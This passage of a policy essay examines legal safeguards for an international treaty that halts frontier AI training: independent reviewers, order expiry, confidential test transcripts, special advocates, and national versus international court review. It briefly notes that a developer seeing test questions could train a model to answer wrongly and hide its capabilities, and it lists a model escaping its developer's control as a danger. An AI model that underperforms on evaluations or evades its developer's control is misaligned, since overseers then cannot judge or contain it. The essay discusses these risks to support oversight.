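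An independent reviewer would need better conditions than the Ombudsperson has had: a fixed term that nobody can renew or cut short, a separate budget and a deputy. The reviewer would also need engineers who can run the model and repeat a disputed test. A test score is easier to check than the hearsay in *Kadi II*, and leaving the checking to lawyers arguing from documents would waste that advantage. Independent engineers may be hard to find, because many people who can do this work have worked for a developer or helped design the tests.

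If the reviewer recommends lifting the halt, the body, like the UN's committee, should have to follow the recommendation unless its members vote to reject it. If the reviewer supports the halt, the ministry still has to write its own decision. It can adopt the reviewer's reasoning, but it should show that it has read the developer's reply, since in 2010 the General Court faulted the Commission for treating the UN's findings as binding.

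### Expiry and retrained models

A halt should expire automatically because evidence about an AI system goes out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after a new finding based on current facts. It also forbids a second provisional order on materially the same facts. Without that rule, a government could impose one short halt after another without ever holding the hearing.

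The bill extends an order to any version the developer makes by further training, and to later models that learn in substantial part from the halted model's outputs. Otherwise the company could alter the model slightly, rename it and carry on. But a company that has removed the dangerous capability also stays bound until somebody confirms the removal. Under the bill, it can apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The timetable above should probably have a similar rule, with the reviewer's engineers doing the new tests.

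### How much test detail to disclose

There are good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. A test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may contain questions and answers that would help someone build one. A developer that saw the exact questions could also train its model to answer them wrongly, so the next test would not show what the model can do.

The developer knows the model better than anyone else and is the most likely to notice a mistake in the evaluation, such as a scoring error or a setting that no real user would have. Hiding the transcripts from the company also protects very little, because if the model can write out the steps for making a pathogen, the developer can get it to do so again. The transcripts still need to stay out of the public file, and perhaps away from most of the company's staff.

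The transcripts should normally go to a small number of the developer's engineers and lawyers who have promised to keep them confidential. Courts already use arrangements like this for trade secrets in commercial cases. The test questions are harder to disclose, but unlike an informer, they can be replaced. The body could disclose the questions it had used and write new ones for the next round. That is expensive because good questions take experts a long time to write, and the body would be tempted to withhold the used questions simply to save money.

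Some material will still have to stay closed, and governments often propose security-cleared advocates to deal with that. Britain has used them, as "special advocates", since 1997. The advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against the government on the person's behalf, but after seeing it generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate could make up for the secrecy if the detained person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions, but not if the open case consisted of general assertions and the government relied mainly on the closed material. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a secret-evidence procedure in *Charkaoui* (2007) partly because it had no such advocate, and upheld the revised version in *Harkat* (2014).

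In 2011 many of the British advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair, and complained that in practice they could not call their own evidence. That would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI test, because a lawyer who can spot a contradiction in a witness statement may have no idea whether a score of 62% depends on the wording of the prompt. A cleared advocate would therefore need a cleared technical expert with access to the model. Even then, the developer should always receive the gist, meaning the capability alleged, the kind of test and the result.

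Judges may also find that the secret material was unnecessary. In *Bank Mellat* the UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, at the Treasury's insistence, and said afterwards that nothing in the closed material had affected its reasoning.

### A binding finding or a recommendation

States could agree that a finding binds them, or that it only recommends a halt which each government must then justify for itself.

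A recommendation is easier to defend in court than a binding finding. The ministry would have to study the evidence before acting, so it would have its own file and reasons. In the United States, a recommendation would also avoid the concern in the methyl bromide case about handing lawmaking power to foreign governments. But recommendations are easy to ignore. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization advised against travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and many governments imposed them anyway. With AI, one government ignoring the advice could defeat it, because a single company could finish the run while its rivals waited.

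A binding finding gives each government more confidence that the others will stop too, and lets a ministry tell its own judges that the country has promised to comply. But the *Kadi* cases showed that a ministry that thinks it has no choice may fail to examine the evidence and then lose in court.

A treaty could combine the two. The finding would oblige every member to impose the provisional halt at once. By day 28 each government would have to decide, based on the file, whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could refuse to continue the halt only for written reasons about the evidence, not because of cost or national advantage. A government that wanted to protect a favored domestic company could still invent technical doubts, but it would have to publish them next to the reviewer's report, where other members' experts could rebut them.

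The treaty could also provide that a state does not breach it by obeying an independent court that lifts a halt because the evidence was insufficient. An American injunction on that ground would then no longer put the United States in breach. The other members would want something in return, such as a right for the body to present its evidence to the court and an automatic retest. It is doubtful that China would accept the exception, since it would mostly benefit countries whose courts rule against their governments.

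In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would complicate a halt by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly mentioned section 8. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A model can cross a capability threshold without posing a "present or impending" danger of that scale. A halt based purely on the threshold might therefore fall outside the exclusivity clause, but the developer would argue that danger was the real reason. Congress could avoid the argument by expressly mentioning section 8 in the law implementing the treaty.

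### A judge before the halt, or afterwards

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would require a judge's approval before the government could suspend an AI model. Among federal agencies and officials, only the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports from the 37-page text that the first suspension would last 45 days.

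The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of letting the model continue (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The criticism is fair, although a judge would surely consider that harm anyway.

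Anthropic had argued since June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous models, under rules designed to prevent overreach. Its head of federal affairs said the company's draft bill translated those ideas into legislative language but left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

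The June controls, which officials imposed after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls", illustrate the case for asking a judge first. A government that has to present evidence in court before it acts is less likely to act on a misunderstanding or a grudge. The judge's approval would also protect the halt if it were challenged later.

Prior approval fits a treaty badly, however, because every country with a data centre involved would need its own judge to agree before anything stopped. If courts in four countries each had a 90% chance of approving a sound finding, and decided independently, the chance that all four would approve it is about 66%. The chance would be higher in practice, since the courts would see the same file and perhaps each other's rulings, but the halt would still have to wait for the slowest court. The developer would also learn of the request and have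 time to copy the model. A judge could avoid this by hearing only the government at first, but approval given that way would be a weaker safeguard.

The FRONTIER Act goes to the other extreme by barring courts from suspending a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, which could take 45 days. At the earlier figure of $4.8 million a day, idle chips could cost $216 million before a judge could look at the evidence. The bill still allows claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but it is not clear that this would cover a complaint like Anthropic's, that a particular decision punished the company for its speech. In the EU, such a bar would very likely fail, because the Court of Justice held in *Factortame* (1990) that national courts must be able to grant interim relief to protect rights under EU law.

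The day-10 check in the timetable is a middle course between the two bills. The authority acts first but must bring the case to a judge within days, as the police must after an arrest. By then the judge has the file and the developer has read the part disclosed to it. The judge should decide only whether the file contains real test results that support the finding, because ten days is too short to settle a scientific dispute. An authority without such results should lose at this stage.

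### Whether the halt continues during a challenge

Legal systems differ on whether a challenge suspends an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lawsuit would not suspend the order unless the court said so, and an action in the EU courts does not suspend a measure either. Under Germany's code of administrative court procedure, a challenge normally suspends an official order until the court has decided, unless a statute excludes this or the authority orders immediate enforcement and gives written reasons. If Germany joined the treaty and used neither exception, a developer there could restart its chips by filing a challenge.

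Automatically suspending a halt would spare the developer losses it could probably never recover, but it could also let the developer finish the training before the court ruled. For a 90-day halt, that risk seems more serious than the losses, provided that someone has examined the evidence early.

A compensation fund would make this fairer. If the reviewer or a court concluded that the evidence had not supported the finding when the body made it, the fund would pay for the idle chips. A mistaken provisional halt of 30 days would cost $144 million at the rate used above. Members or developers could pay into the fund in advance. The money should not come out of the body's operating budget, because officials might then become too timid to make a finding. The fund should not pay for lost market share, which nobody could calculate reliably.

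If a judge lifts a halt, the order could take effect a few days later so that the government can appeal. The EU's judges gave the Council three months in 2008, but a delay that long would outlast most of the halt. Five days would be enough for an appeal court to decide whether to keep the chips off.

### Whether an international tribunal could replace national courts

A treaty might instead send every challenge to a single international tribunal. Developers in all countries would then get the same answer, and no national court could make an exception. Advocate General Maduro gave this idea some support in his 2008 opinion, where he suggested that EU courts might not need to intervene if the UN had a genuine independent tribunal. A ruling on football makes it less likely that EU courts would give up review entirely.

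In 2015 RFC Seraing, a Belgian football club, made deals with a Maltese investment company to finance players, according to EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025). The deals broke the rules of FIFA, football's world governing body, which sanctioned the club. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Switzerland, upheld FIFA's decision, and Switzerland's Federal Court refused to set the award aside. The club and the company had also sued in Belgium, according to ARIA's *Once Upon a Time in RFC Seraing*, and Belgium's highest court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Belgian courts had to treat the award as final.

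On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts must be able to carry out an "in-depth judicial review" of whether such an award is consistent with EU public policy, meaning the EU's most basic rules. They must set aside any national law or sports rule that prevents this review. The ruling applies to disputes connected with sport as an economic activity in the EU. Review by a Swiss court was not enough, because Switzerland is outside the EU and its judges do not apply EU law.

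The court accepted that sports bodies may have good reasons for compulsory arbitration, such as settling disputes uniformly, according to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*. The same reasons would apply to a treaty tribunal on halts. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* criticizes the judgment and warns that it invites courts to interfere with arbitration outside the usual procedures for setting aside or enforcing an award.

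EU judges would have more reason to defer to a treaty tribunal than to a sports tribunal, because states would create it and could guarantee its judges' independence. In 2019 the Court of Justice approved an investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada. But that tribunal can only award money, and it cannot annul a European law or decide how much the EU should protect the public. A tribunal that made the final decision on whether a European company may train a model would affect that company's rights much more directly, so EU judges would probably insist on checking at least whether the hearing was fair.

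National courts might review little beyond the law. The review that *Seraing* requires takes the facts largely as the arbitrators found them, so if a tribunal with its own engineers had found that a model crossed the threshold, a court in Paris would have no obvious reason to repeat the tests. Courts elsewhere would probably take a similar approach. A good tribunal would leave national judges with less to review, but it would not replace them. British judges are reluctant to give up review even when a statute seems to exclude it, as they showed in *Privacy International* (2019), and American courts would need a statute from Congress before they treated the tribunal's decisions as law. The tribunal would also have to be faster than the process in Seraing's case, where the ruling came ten years after the financing agreement.

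### Whether review weakens the international body

Many supporters of a halt will think these safeguards favor developers. Each step gives a well-funded company another chance to delay, and each court is another place where the halt can fail. Judge Ziemele gave a similar warning in *Al-Dulimi*. The risk is greater for a halt than for sanctions, because an asset freeze still mostly works if a little money gets out, while a halt that fails in one country may have failed altogether.

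The complaint about delay is the weaker one. In the timetable above, the chips stop on day 0 and the hearing, the reviewer and the judge come afterwards, so review would affect how long the halt lasts but not when it starts. The complaint about gaps is much harder to answer, and no procedure can remove the risk that one judge gets it wrong.

In *The Power of Process* (2016), a book on Security Council sanctions, the legal scholar Devika Hovell argues that fair process makes decisions more accurate, treats the people affected with respect, and gives the wider public a reason to accept the result. She also warns against simply copying domestic court procedures into the UN. In an earlier article, she described national judges' rulings as part of a dialogue with the Council, which can correct itself in response. The history of the Ombudsperson fits this description fairly well.

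Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in *Between Fragmentation and Democracy* (2017) that governments, especially powerful ones, can use international bodies to escape the checks they face at home. National courts can restore some of those checks, and they do it best when judges in several countries follow each other's reasoning, because then no single country bears the consequences of standing up to the rest. Similarly, a government might support an AI halt finding because it wanted to slow a foreign rival, or to punish a company at home and blame a treaty for it. A court that asked for the test results would make both harder.

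Their argument works best where courts are independent, which is true in only some of the countries that matter for AI. If American and European judges cooperated in demanding evidence while Chinese judges declined to hear the case, only one side would face scrutiny. Hovell's argument has a different limit. The Security Council could take a decade of litigation to improve its procedure because no single mistake about a listed person threatened the whole system. An AI body that released one dangerous model through a procedural error might not get a second chance to learn from the courts.

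On balance the case for review seems stronger, mainly because developers will sue whether or not review exists, and a judge who has been given no evidence or reasons is most likely to lift the halt. The biggest difficulty is still that courts differ so much between countries, which is a reason to spend more on an independent reviewer than on any other part of the procedure. A Chinese developer could bring its test results to that reviewer even if no court in China would look at them, and an American developer could see that its rival had gone through the same process.
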